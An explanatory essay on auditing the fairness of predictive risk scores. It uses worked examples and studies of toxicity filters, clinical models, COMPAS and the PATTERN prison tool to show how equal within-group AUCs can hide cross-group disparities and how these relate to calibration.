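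Reweighting has a serious limitation, which Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. If the features determine risk in the same way in both groups, even a very poor model that ignores group membership will pass when you match people on their features. Matching on scores also fails to detect poor measurement, because a calibrated model based only on a bad test will give most people middling scores. So "case mix explains the gap" means only that people with similar recorded information get similarly good predictions.

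Researchers have to test patients again to find out whether the information itself is worse for one group. Repeating a test on the same people shows how often its results disagree, and comparing it with a more reliable test shows how often it is wrong. Experts can check the labels by reviewing a sample of outcomes from each group without seeing the scores. Petersen and colleagues warn that the existing data alone cannot reveal biased labels, because a real difference between groups can look the same as one produced by biased labels.

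### Can worse predictions be unjust in themselves?

Some philosophers think a gap can wrong people even before anyone acts on the scores. Lazar and Stone, in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), propose that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. They point out that researchers and engineers often treat advantaged people as the normal case. For example, software that monitors students during exams works worse for darker skin partly because cameras were designed around lighter skin. In their view, models that repeat this pattern help sustain the injustice that produced it.

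Their principle does not rule out every gap. They care most about whether the worse performance is avoidable, and they accept that an innocent statistical cause, such as a difference in how risks are spread, makes a gap less unjust. If nothing further could be learned about the people in group B, the AUC of 0.60 would be unfortunate but hard to blame on the model.

But "true risk" always depends on what someone chose to record. The people in group B have risks of 40% and 60% given the current information, and a better test might show that their risks are 10% and 90%. If developers spent years finding good predictors for group A and never looked for any for group B, the model could be the best possible one for its data and group B would still have a reasonable complaint. I think that complaint would be about the research rather than the ranking, but no less serious.

 

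A gap is therefore a good reason to look for better information about the group with the lower AUC, even when the audit finds no fault in the model. In a dermatology example given by Petersen and colleagues, retraining models on additional images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses greatly reduced the performance differences between skin colours. Until better information exists, Roller and colleagues would still allow doctors to use an unequal model if it comes with a leaflet, like the one in a medicine packet, that lists its performance for each group. They add that such warnings must not be used as an excuse to leave the model as it is.

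### Levelling down

If the only goal is to close the gap between group AUCs, making predictions worse for the group with the higher AUC will achieve it. Philosophers call this levelling down. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the simplest method, which is to replace some of a model's predictions with coin tosses.

In the opening example, replacing three quarters of group A's scores with a coin toss between 0.1 and 0.9 lowers its AUC to exactly 0.60, which closes the gap with group B. With a threshold of 0.5, wrong decisions rise from 10 to 40 per 100 people in group A and stay at 40 per 100 in group B, so nobody is better off.

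Coin tosses would equalize group AUCs by making the scores worse, and training a model to have equal AUCs can have a similar effect if the lower AUC is already as high as that group's data allow. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many fairness methods level down because they measure only the difference between groups and ignore how well each group fares. They object to losses for one group that bring no gain to another. In medicine, such losses do direct harm and waste an opportunity to help the badly served group.

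Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead, such as a minimum TPR. At a threshold of 0.5, the model finds 60% of the positives in group B. A hospital that required 80% could also flag a randomly chosen half of the people scored 0.4. Per 100 people, this would reduce missed positives from 20 to 10 but increase false alarms from 20 to 35, which may well be worthwhile for a dangerous disease with a harmless follow-up test. It would not improve the ranking. Raising group B's AUC above 0.60 would still require better information about its members.

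## Why equal group AUCs can hide unequal treatment

Two groups can have identical ROC curves and still fare very differently at the same threshold. Suppose the scores in each class follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, the negatives average 0 and the positives average 1. In group B, the negatives average 1 and the positives average 2. Within each group the two means are one standard deviation apart, so both AUCs are Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. The AUC gap is zero, and so is ABROCA, the area between the groups' curves. But a threshold of 1 gives these rates:

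| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 50% | 84% |
| FPR | 16% | 50% |

If a high score leads to a penalty, negatives in group B are three times as likely to be wrongly penalized as negatives in group A. If a high score leads to treatment, half the positives in group A go untreated, compared with 16% in group B.

The within-group AUCs are equal because adding the same amount to every score in a group doesn't change the order within that group. If you added 100 points to every score in group B, all its members would rank above everyone in group A, but both AUCs would still be 0.76.

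But decisions compare people from different groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, half of them ill, and a clinic offers its 420 places to the people with the highest scores. The last place goes to someone with a score of about 2. Group B gets 329 places and group A gets 91. Only 79 of the 500 ill people in group A get a place, the same as the number of healthy people in group B who get one.

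### The cross-group AUC

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a measure for these comparisons, the cross-group AUC or xAUC:

xAUC(A, B) = the chance that a random positive from group A scores above a random negative from group B.

Their formula counts each tie as zero. Counting each tie as half, as the ordinary AUC does, makes the two measures comparable when a score has few levels.

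Any pair of groups has two cross-group AUCs. In the example, positives in group A and negatives in group B have the same distribution of scores, so xAUC(A, B) is 0.50. Positives in group B score two points higher on average than negatives in group A, so xAUC(B, A) is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92. The score is therefore no better than chance at telling an ill person in group A from a healthy person in group B, but it ranks an ill person in group B above a healthy person in group A 92% of the time.

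The table shows what happens as the shift between the groups grows. Both within-group AUCs are 0.76 in every row.

| Points added to group B's scores | xAUC(A, B) | xAUC(B, A) | FPR in group B at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 84% |

Any ordinary AUC function can compute a cross-group AUC from the positives of one group and the negatives of the other. DeLong's method gives the standard error. The two cross-group AUCs use different people, so the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. In the earlier audit, one group had 200 positives and 800 negatives, and the other had 20 and 80. If both cross-group AUCs were 0.75, the standard error of their difference would be 0.070, so this comparison is about as imprecise as the AUC gap.

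A low xAUC(A, B) can mean that group A's positives score too low, that group B's negatives score too high, or both. Kallus and Zhou therefore also compare each group's positives with all negatives, and each group's negatives with all positives. In the example, with equal numbers in each class and group, a positive from group A outscores a random negative 63% of the time, and a positive from group B does so 84% of the time. A random positive outscores a negative from group A 84% of the time and a negative from group B 63% of the time, so the shift affects both classes equally.

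Real scores show the same pattern. Kallus and Zhou trained a model to predict coronary heart disease within ten years from the records of 4,658 people in the Framingham study. The AUC was 0.768 for both men and women. But when a man who developed the disease was compared with a woman who did not, the man scored higher 79.5% of the time. When the woman developed it and the man did not, she scored higher only 73.7% of the time. On the bell-curve model, this gap corresponds to a shift of about 0.13 standard deviations, much smaller than in the invented example.

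In one income dataset, comparisons within each group favour Black people, while comparisons across groups favour white people. A score predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year had a higher AUC for Black people (0.923) than for white people (0.898). Yet Black high earners outscored white low earners 86.5% of the time, while white high earners outscored Black low earners 94.4% of the time. A lender who used such a score might turn down high-earning Black applicants more often than high-earning white applicants, even though the AUC is higher for Black people.

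### How the parts make up the overall AUC

Every pair of one positive and one negative is either within a group or between two groups, so the overall AUC is a weighted average of the within-group and cross-group AUCs:

AUC = sum over all groups a and b of (a's share of the positives) × (b's share of the negatives) × xAUC(a, b),

where xAUC(a, a) is the within-group AUC. In the bell-curve example, with equal numbers in each class and group, each of the four parts has a weight of one quarter:

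AUC = (0.76 + 0.76 + 0.50 + 0.92)/4 = 0.735.

The overall AUC is lower than the AUC in either group. This can happen because the AUC is non-collapsible, meaning that its overall value need not be a weighted average of its values in the groups. The TPR is collapsible because the overall TPR is the average of the groups' TPRs, weighted by their numbers of positives, so it always lies between the lowest and highest group values.

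The ROC curves show why the overall AUC falls. At a threshold of 1, the overall FPR is 33% and the overall TPR is 67%, halfway between the two groups' points. Both points lie on the same curve, which bulges upward, so their midpoint is below it. At an FPR of 33%, each group's TPR is 71%.

With different base rates, the overall AUC can also be higher than the AUC in both groups, as it was for the score that gave everyone their group's base rate. In the bell-curve example, suppose the groups are equal in size and the scores within each class and group stay exactly as they were:

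| Base rate in group A | Base rate in group B | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.735 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.85 |

In the last row, 64% of all pairs consist of a positive from group B and a negative from group A, and the score orders those pairs very well. A developer could therefore raise the overall AUC by adding group membership to the model, without improving the ranking inside either group.

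### False alarms and misses in a toxicity filter

Developers of software that moderates online comments use cross-group AUCs to find out which kind of error a filter makes. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, studied models that score how toxic a comment is, meaning how likely it is to drive people out of a conversation. Their groups consist of comments that mention a particular identity, and they call all the other comments the background. They compute three AUCs for each group:

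| Measure | Positives (toxic) | Negatives (harmless) | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | From the group | From the group | The model ranks comments within the group poorly |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | From the background | From the group | Harmless comments in the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | From the group | From the background | Toxic comments in the group score too low, so false negatives are likely |

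The subgroup AUC is the same as the within-group AUC, and the BPSN and BNSP AUCs are cross-group AUCs between one group and everything else. In the bell-curve example, with group B as the subgroup, the BPSN AUC is 0.50 and the BNSP AUC is 0.92.

Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of the model behind Perspective, a public service for scoring comments. For one test set, they made 77,000 simple sentences by inserting 50 identity terms into templates. Half of the sentences were clearly toxic and half clearly harmless, whichever term they contained.

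| Term | Subgroup AUC, early version | BPSN AUC, early version | BNSP AUC, early version | BPSN AUC, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

In the early version, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it, so any threshold that caught most toxic sentences would also have blocked many harmless ones that used the word. An auditor who looked only at the subgroup AUCs would have missed this problem and approved the early version.

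The early version had learned to associate such words with abuse. In a separate collection of 1.8 million real comments, 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. For the later version, the developers added harmless comments containing the affected terms to the training data. Many of the added comments were short, and among the real comments, the later version improved mostly on short ones.

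Cross-group AUCs can also miss unequal treatment, because they fall only when a shift in one group's scores is large enough to put positives below negatives. Suppose all harmless comments score 0.1 and all toxic ones 0.6 in one group, while in the other they score 0.3 and 0.8. Every within-group and cross-group AUC is 1, but a threshold of 0.2 would block every harmless comment in the second group and none in the first.

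To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues compare a group's scores with the background's, separately for positives and negatives. Their average equality gap is the chance that a random positive from the group outscores a random positive from the background, minus one half. A second version does the same for negatives. The gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither side tends to score higher. Both versions are 0.5 for the second group of comments and 0.26 for group B in the bell-curve example. Anyone who codes the measure should check the sign, because the paper also gives an integral formula whose sign is opposite to that of the values in its tables.

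### A shift in a model of survival

Many medical models predict when an event will happen, and some patients leave a study before it does. Researchers often evaluate these models with the concordance index, the chance that, of two people, the one whose event comes first has the higher score. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) splits this index by group in the same way as the AUC. It shows mathematically that increasing the shift between two groups improves the ranking in one direction and worsens it in the other, while the index within each group stays the same.

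One of their data sets covers 7,874 people aged 50 or over in a Minnesota county. They used it to predict deaths, first with sex as a predictor and then without it. In this kind of model, including sex adds a fixed amount to the score of everyone of one sex, as in the bell-curve example.

| | Among men | Among women | A man died before a woman | A woman died before a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sex as a predictor | 0.598 | 0.668 | 0.805 | 0.426 |
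| Without it | 0.601 | 0.669 | 0.641 | 0.628 |

Removing sex from the model almost closed the cross-group gap and hardly changed the ranking within each sex. But removing a variable helps only if it can't be predicted from the others. When the researchers altered two blood measurements for every woman so that sex could be predicted from them, the gap returned even in the model without sex (0.775 against 0.465).

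Wang and colleagues conclude that women would lose out if a clinic used the models to allocate preventive care. The table alone is not enough to support that conclusion, because it doesn't show whether men really did die sooner than women with the same measurements. If they did, the men's higher scores reflect a real difference.

The same paper tests PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equation for the risk of cardiovascular disease, on about 20,000 patients. The concordance index was higher among women (0.825) than among men (0.745). When the equation compared a man with a woman, it ordered the pair correctly 81.5% of the time if the man had the earlier event and 75.5% if the woman did. It therefore ranked women too low more often in these comparisons, although the values within each sex would suggest that it works better for women.

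### One number for each group

Cross-group AUCs become hard to interpret when there are many groups. Four groups produce 16 AUCs, including the four within-group ones. In August 2026, Wang, Hong and colleagues proposed a single value for each group in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*. Their group-level AUC uses every pair in which at least one person belongs to the group. They argue that clinics usually apply the same threshold to everyone, so what counts as high risk depends on the whole population.

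They tested PREVENT on 166,088 patients, of whom 2,934 had a heart attack, a stroke or another event caused by narrowed arteries. They did the analysis twice, first using the AUC for whether patients had an event, and then using the concordance index for the time to the event.

| Patients | Within-group AUC | Group-level AUC | Within-group concordance | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
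| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

The within-group AUCs for the two ethnic groups are almost equal, but the group-level AUCs differ by 0.075. The researchers take this as evidence that the new group-level measure detects a disparity that the within-group AUC does not.

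The last column reverses the order. PREVENT ranks Hispanic patients less well than non-Hispanic patients by the group-level AUC, but better by the group-level concordance index. Asian patients move from last to first among the three racial groups. The group-level value for patients with public insurance is far above the within-group value in one analysis and below it in the other. The paper describes the two patterns as "related but not identical" and does not explain the reversal.

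Both analyses use the same patients and scores. Because the event is rare, both mostly compare someone who had it with someone who did not, so the within-group values nearly agree. The group-level values should nearly agree too, unless the length of follow-up differed enormously between groups.

The values may differ because each analysis gave most of the weight to a different kind of pair. If Hispanic patients have lower scores on average, pairs with a Hispanic positive would be in the wrong order more often than usual, and pairs with a Hispanic negative less often. Counting mainly the first kind would give a low value, and counting mainly the second kind a high one. That would also fit the other groups in the table. But this is only a guess, because the published definitions include both kinds of pair in both analyses.

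Until someone explains the reversal, these figures cannot show which patients PREVENT serves worse. At most, they suggest that some groups' scores are higher than others'. The cross-group AUCs in each direction would show this more clearly.

The group-level AUC also has a problem when there are only two groups, because every cross-group pair then counts towards both groups' values. In the bell-curve example, with equal numbers in each class and group, the group-level AUC is (0.76 + 0.50 + 0.92)/3 = 0.73 for both A and B. The two values would stay equal however large the shift. Wang, Hong and colleagues say that ignoring the direction of each comparison makes the measure easier to interpret, but the direction is needed to identify which group is disadvantaged.

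### A perfect score with a cross-group gap

Cross-group AUCs can differ even when a score states everyone's risk correctly. Take two new groups of 100 people. Half the people in group A have a risk of 0.2 and half a risk of 0.6. In group B the risks are 0.4 and 0.8. Each person's score is exactly their risk:

| Group | Score | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 30 | 20 |
| A | 0.2 | 10 | 40 |
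| B | 0.8 | 40 | 10 |
| B | 0.4 | 20 | 30 |

Counting pairs gives the within-group, cross-group and overall AUCs:

| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | In the right order (ties count half) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2,400 | 1,700 | 0.708 |
| B | B | 2,400 | 1,700 | 0.708 |
| A | B | 1,600 | 900 | 0.56 |
| B | A | 3,600 | 3,200 | 0.89 |
| Either | Either | 10,000 | 7,500 | 0.75 |

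The within-group AUCs are equal, but the cross-group AUCs differby 0.33 even though nothing is wrong with the score. The base rate is 60% in group B and 40% in group A, so people in group B tend to have higher scores, including those who turn out negative. A real difference in risk can give an accurate score unequal cross-group AUCs, just as case mix can give it unequal within-group AUCs.

Borkan and colleagues write that variation in their AUCs across groups "likely indicates a problematic bias". That is reasonable for their template sentences, where toxicity can be determined from the text alone, so a good model could rank every toxic sentence above every non-toxic one. The same reasoning does not apply to predicting heart disease or loan defaults, where people with identical records can have different outcomes.

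The score in the bell-curve example could be either faulty or accurate, depending on the base rates. If half of each group is positive, a score of 1 corresponds to a 62% risk in group A and a 38% risk in group B, so the score overstates the risk in group B relative to group A. But if the base rates are 38% in group A and 62% in group B, a score of 1 corresponds to a 50% risk in both groups, and every other score also corresponds to the same risk in both. The within-group AUCs, cross-group AUCs, TPRs and FPRs don't depend on the base rates, so they are identical in the two cases. To tell the cases apart, an auditor has to compare the groups' observed risks at each score, which requires outcomes recorded equally reliably in both groups.

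In *FairPOT*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) try to remove the gap by moving a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's scores, starting from the highest, towards the distribution of the other group's scores. They report that this often reduces the difference between the cross-group AUCs with a slight drop in overall AUC, and that it sometimes raises the overall AUC.

In the bell-curve example, subtracting one point from every score in group B makes all the AUCs 0.76. This raises the overall AUC from 0.735 when the base rates are equal, because it corrects an error, but lowers it from 0.786 when they are 38% and 62%, because it removes correct information about risk.

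In the example where each score equals the true risk, adding 0.2 to every score in group A would give both groups the same scores, 0.4 and 0.8. The overall AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.70, and the score would overstate the risk of everyone in group A by 20 percentage points. The cross-group gap would reverse, with xAUC(A, B) at 0.75 and xAUC(B, A) at 0.67.

### Calibration and equal error rates

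Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that if a score is calibrated in two groups with different base rates, and it does not predict perfectly, then the average score must differ between the groups for positives, negatives or both.

The proof is short. Let b be a group's base rate, p the average score of its positives and n the average score of its negatives. If the score is calibrated, the average score of the whole group equals the base rate:

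b × p + (1 − b) × n = b.

Rearranging gives

b × (1 − p) = (1 − b) × n.

Suppose p and n are the same in both groups. If n is above zero, dividing gives b/(1 − b) = n/(1 − p), so the base rates must be equal too. The base rates can differ only if n is 0 and p is 1, which means every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1.

In the example, positives have an average score of 0.50 in group A and 0.67 in group B, and negatives average 0.33 and 0.50. These averages differ even though the score always predicts true risk. *Towards Fair Predictions* describes the exception as a model that "always predicts true risk", but the exception holds only when the recorded information fully determines the outcome.

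People often summarise the result by saying that calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold when base rates differ. That is true if the error rates have to be equal at every threshold, because each class would then have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so the same average. At a single threshold, both can hold:

| Group | Score | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
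| A | 0.73 | 32 | 12 |
| A | 0.14 | 8 | 48 |
| B | 0.86 | 48 | 8 |
| B | 0.27 | 12 | 32 |

The score is calibrated in both groups (apart from rounding), and the base rates are 40% and 60%. At a threshold of 0.5, both groups have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20%, yet the cross-group AUCs are 0.64 and 0.96. Like the ordinary AUC, the cross-group AUC averages over thresholds, so the two values can differ widely even when the groups' error rates are equal at the threshold in use.

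The direction of the difference can also mislead, because which group has the higher FPR can depend on the threshold. In the earlier example with risks of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the cross-group AUCs suggest that negatives in group B score too high. Group B's FPR is higher than group A's at a threshold of 0.4 (100% versus 33%) but lower at 0.5 (25% versus 33%).

When equal error rates conflict with calibration with a shared threshold, there are serious arguments for both. The argument for equal error rates is that people who will never have the outcome should not face a greater chance of a false alarm because the outcome is more common in their group. The argument for calibration with a shared threshold is that people with the same risk should get the same treatment. In the bell-curve example with base rates of 38% and 62%, equal error rates would require a threshold of 1 (a 50% risk) in group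 A and 2 (a 73% risk) in group B. A person with a 60% risk would then be treated in group A but not in group B.

If the groups have equal base rates, the same two thresholds both correspond to a risk of 62%. Using a separate threshold for each group then gives the groups equal error rates and treats people with equal risks alike. The two goals no longer conflict because the shift was a fault in the score.

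*Towards Fair Predictions* favours judging scores by how they rank people with known outcomes. One of its reasons, that a perfectly calibrated score could still put everyone in the wrong order, is mistaken. Among people with a higher calibrated score, a larger share is positive, so the overall AUC of a calibrated score is never below 0.5. The paper's better argument is that ranking matters when help is scarce. On a waiting list, moving one person up moves another down, so the order between groups decides who gets help first. If a cheap preventive service is open to everyone who qualifies, the order matters less than whether the stated risks are right and which errors the threshold produces.

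## Two criminal risk scores defended by equal AUCs

The makers of two American criminal risk scores have cited similar AUCs for different racial groups as evidence of fairness. COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and PATTERN is a tool the US government uses in federal prisons. Under both scores, Black people who did not reoffend were about twice as likely to get a higher-risk label as white people who did not reoffend.

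### What ProPublica and Northpointe each measured

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, an article for the news organisation ProPublica, described COMPAS as biased against Black people. The tool gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The technical companion to the article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, combined medium and high into one "higher risk" label and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its counts give these figures:

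| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders labelled higher risk (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk (1 − TPR) | 28% | 48% |
| People labelled higher risk who reoffended (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| AUC of the two-level label (calculated here) | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The difference in FPR remained when ProPublica counted only high scores, not medium ones, as positive. Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

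In *Response to ProPublica*, the developer, Northpointe, which has since become Equivant, "unequivocally" rejected the finding of racial bias. As Kallus and Zhou recount, it argued that the AUCs were similar for both races, which it called "accuracy equity". It also argued that a given score or label meant much the same for both. *Algorithmic Fairness*, an online notebook that reworks the data, quotes a *Washington Post* example in which 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

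ProPublica did not dispute the first point. Its own analysis found a concordance index of 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. Citing the AUCs therefore rebutted a claim that ProPublica had not made, that COMPAS sorts Black defendants less well than white defendants. A tool can easily work worse for a group that its developers knew less about, so the claim is worth checking when someone does make it, and comparing AUCs is a sensible way to do so.

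But the AUCs are not evidence against the charge about error rates. When a score has only two levels, its AUC is the average of its TPR and specificity. These are 72% and 55% for Black defendants, and 52% and 77% for white defendants. The averages are nearly equal even though the label errs towards harshness for Black defendants and leniency for white defendants. The difference appears in comparisons across groups. If ties count as half, a Black reoffender outranks a white non-reoffender 74% of the time, while a white reoffender outranks a Black non-reoffender only 54% of the time.

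Northpointe's second argument was stronger. Unequal FPRs do not establish ProPublica's claim that COMPAS often predicted a higher risk for Black defendants than they actually posed. Among defendants labelled higher risk, a slightly larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants went on to reoffend. Equalising the error rates would have widened this difference. If the TPR and FPR for Black defendants had matched those for white defendants, about 70% of the Black defendants labelled higher risk would have reoffended, compared with 59% of the white ones.

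So both sets of figures can be right. ProPublica calculated what share of the people who did not reoffend had been labeled higher risk, while Northpointe calculated what share of the people with the same label reoffended, which is what a judge reading the label needs to know. Neither result shows whether the county should have used one threshold for everyone, or how much harm a wrong label does.

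In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica objected that the company had compared the races without adjusting for age, sex and prior crimes. After adjusting for these, ProPublica found that Black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable white defendants. The objection is reasonable, because calibration by race does not rule out errors for other groups, such as women. Among people rated high risk, 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

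*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica's data also included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this error lowers the PPV but hardly changes the FPR or the TPR, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. With the same error rates and the corrected base rate, about 52% of all defendants labelled higher risk would have reoffended, not the 61% that ProPublica's table suggests.

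### A score trained on the COMPAS data

Kallus and Zhou used the same records to test whether similar AUCs can hide a disparity between groups. They trained their own model on 6,167 defendants because COMPAS has only ten possible scores, too few for a detailed ranking. Their positive class is people who did *not* reoffend within two years, so a higher score means lower predicted risk, the reverse of COMPAS.

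| Person who should score higher (safer) | Person who should score lower | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Black non-reoffender | Black reoffender | 0.737 |
| White non-reoffender | White reoffender | 0.701 |
| Black non-reoffender | White reoffender | 0.604 |
| White non-reoffender | Black reoffender | 0.813 |

The model ranked a Black person who did not reoffend as safer than a white reoffender only 60% of the time. A reader who took "positive" to mean a reoffender would wrongly conclude that the model was too lenient towards Black reoffenders. Judged by the within-group AUCs alone, the model would seem to work slightly better for Black defendants.

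Further comparisons show where the errors fall. A random non-reoffender ranked as safer than a Black reoffender 77% of the time, but safer than a white reoffender only 64% of the time. Kallus and Zhou conclude that the disparity comes more from giving white reoffenders the benefit of the doubt than from ranking Black non-reoffenders too low. A second learning algorithm gave nearly the same results. (The paper describes the outcome as violent reoffending, but its sample is almost the same size as ProPublica's for any reoffending, 6,172, and much larger than the one for violent reoffending, 4,020.)

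The gap of 0.21 between the cross-group AUCs does not prove that the model misstates anyone's risk. Kallus and Zhou report that the model was well calibrated for both races, and they caution that treating the gap as unfair involves a moral assumption when base rates differ. Suppose scores follow bell curves of equal spread, a score ranks people about as well as their model did, and the base rates are those in ProPublica's file. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated score would then have cross-group AUCs of about 0.56 and 0.84, which is a wider gap.

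The audit does refute a broader reading of "accuracy equity". Similar AUCs within each group cannot show that Black and white defendants fare equally well when a court or social service ranks them on one list.

### PATTERN and the claim of neutrality

The First Step Act of 2018 lets many federal prisoners earn time credits towards earlier release by taking part in programmes. It also required a tool to assess their risk, which became the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN). The tool adds up points for factors such as age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed courses. Men and women have two separate scales each, one for any reoffending and one for violent reoffending.

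Each scale has four bands. On the general scale for men, up to 5 points is minimum risk, 6 to 39 is low, 40 to 54 is medium, and 55 or more is high. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of participation. They earn 5 more if they are in the minimum or low band on both scales and their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments. The threshold between low and medium can therefore change a prisoner's release date. In September, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to manage the credits.

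A 2020 Justice Department report, which Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues quote, called PATTERN "a neutral assessment tool, as evidenced by the nearly equal scores" that racial groups had on the AUC. This goes further than Northpointe's reply, which cited calibration as well as AUCs. A tool can have nearly equal AUCs across groups and still score one whole group too high.

The department later conceded part of this in a 2021 report, also quoted by Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. It called the AUC "less useful for gauging the accuracy of a risk tool as used in practice" and acknowledged that the AUC does not show how accurate the high-risk label is. In April 2022 the attorney general changed the thresholds on the general scales, partly to reduce racial and ethnic disparities. The AUC, which had supposedly shown the tool to be neutral, does not depend on thresholds, so it could not reflect this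 change.

### What the latest validation report found

The most recent validation on the list that the Federal Bureau of Prisons had online in January 2026 is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). It covers 40,293 people released between October 2018 and September 2019. Reoffending means rearrest or return to federal custody within three years. For men on the general scale, using the last score before release:

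| | AUC | Reoffended: minimum band | Low | Medium | High | Non-reoffenders in medium or high band (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.799 | 12% | 32% | 63% | 80% | 19% |
| Black | 0.753 | 7% | 30% | 55% | 76% | 41% |
| Hispanic | 0.768 | 7% | 31% | 58% | 76% | 23% |
| Native American | 0.734 | 12% | 56% | 78% | 87% | 41% |
| Asian | 0.860 | 3% | 20% | 53% | 80% | 12% |

The rates for each band come from the counts in the report's appendix. Some are imprecise, because only 34 Native American men were in the minimum band and about 75 Asian men were in each of the top two bands.

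The AUCs are no longer "nearly equal" for men. They differ by 0.046 between white and Black men, with a 95% interval of about 0.035 to 0.057 derived from the published intervals. For women on the general scale, the AUC is slightly higher for Black women (0.783) than for white women (0.775). All these AUCs support the modest claim that PATTERN ranks people much better than chance within each group.

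In every risk band, Black men reoffended less often than white men, so the same label overstated their risk relative to white men's. The National Institute of Justice estimates that, compared with white men with the same score, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. Native American men in the low band reoffended about as often as Black men in the medium band. The AUCs for Black and Native American men are similar, so a reader who saw only the AUCs could not tell which group's risk the score overstates and which group's it understates.

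The direction of the difference also depends on the scale. On the violent scale, Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to be rearrested for violence.

Cross-group AUCs can be calculated from the published counts for the four bands of the men's general scale. A Black reoffender outranks a white non-reoffender 84% of the time, and a white reoffender outranks a Black non-reoffender 63% of the time, counting ties as half. This gap of 0.21 is as large as the one Kallus and Zhou found, but the base rates are closer here, at 50% for Black men and 43% for white men. On the bell-curve model, a calibrated score would have a gap of only about 0.13. Different base rates explain much of PATTERN's gap but probably not all of it, which fits the finding that the scale overstates Black men's risk.

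The institute no longer treats AUCs as proof of neutrality, although the report's chapter on racial and ethnic neutrality still includes them by race and the institute still cites PATTERN's accuracy in all five groups. It gives priority to whether people with the same score reoffend equally often across groups. It calls such differences "a form of racial bias" and names them as its leading concern about the tool. It also publishes each group's PPV, FPR and full counts, so outsiders can run checks that AUCs alone would not allow.

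The figures may not apply to the prisoners PATTERN now affects. Everyone in the sample left prison before the tool came into use in January 2020, so the researchers scored them from old records. Only 57% of the men would have been legally eligible for the extra credits, and the report does not give AUCs by race for that group. The next validation was due to cover the first prisoners released after PATTERN came into use.

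### Rearrest is an imperfect record of offending

All these figures depend on arrests, directly or through returns to custody. Police miss some people who commit crimes and arrest some who have done nothing wrong. Records add further mistakes. ProPublica linked scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

An invented example shows how uneven policing can distort an audit. Two groups each have 1,000 people, 400 of whom reoffend. In both groups, a score flags 80% of the reoffenders and 20% of the others. Police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in group A but only half of those in group B, regardless of their scores, and they never arrest anyone who didn't reoffend.

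| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for actual reoffending | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AUC for rearrest | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 73% | 73% |
| Flagged people whom police rearrest | 55% | 36% |

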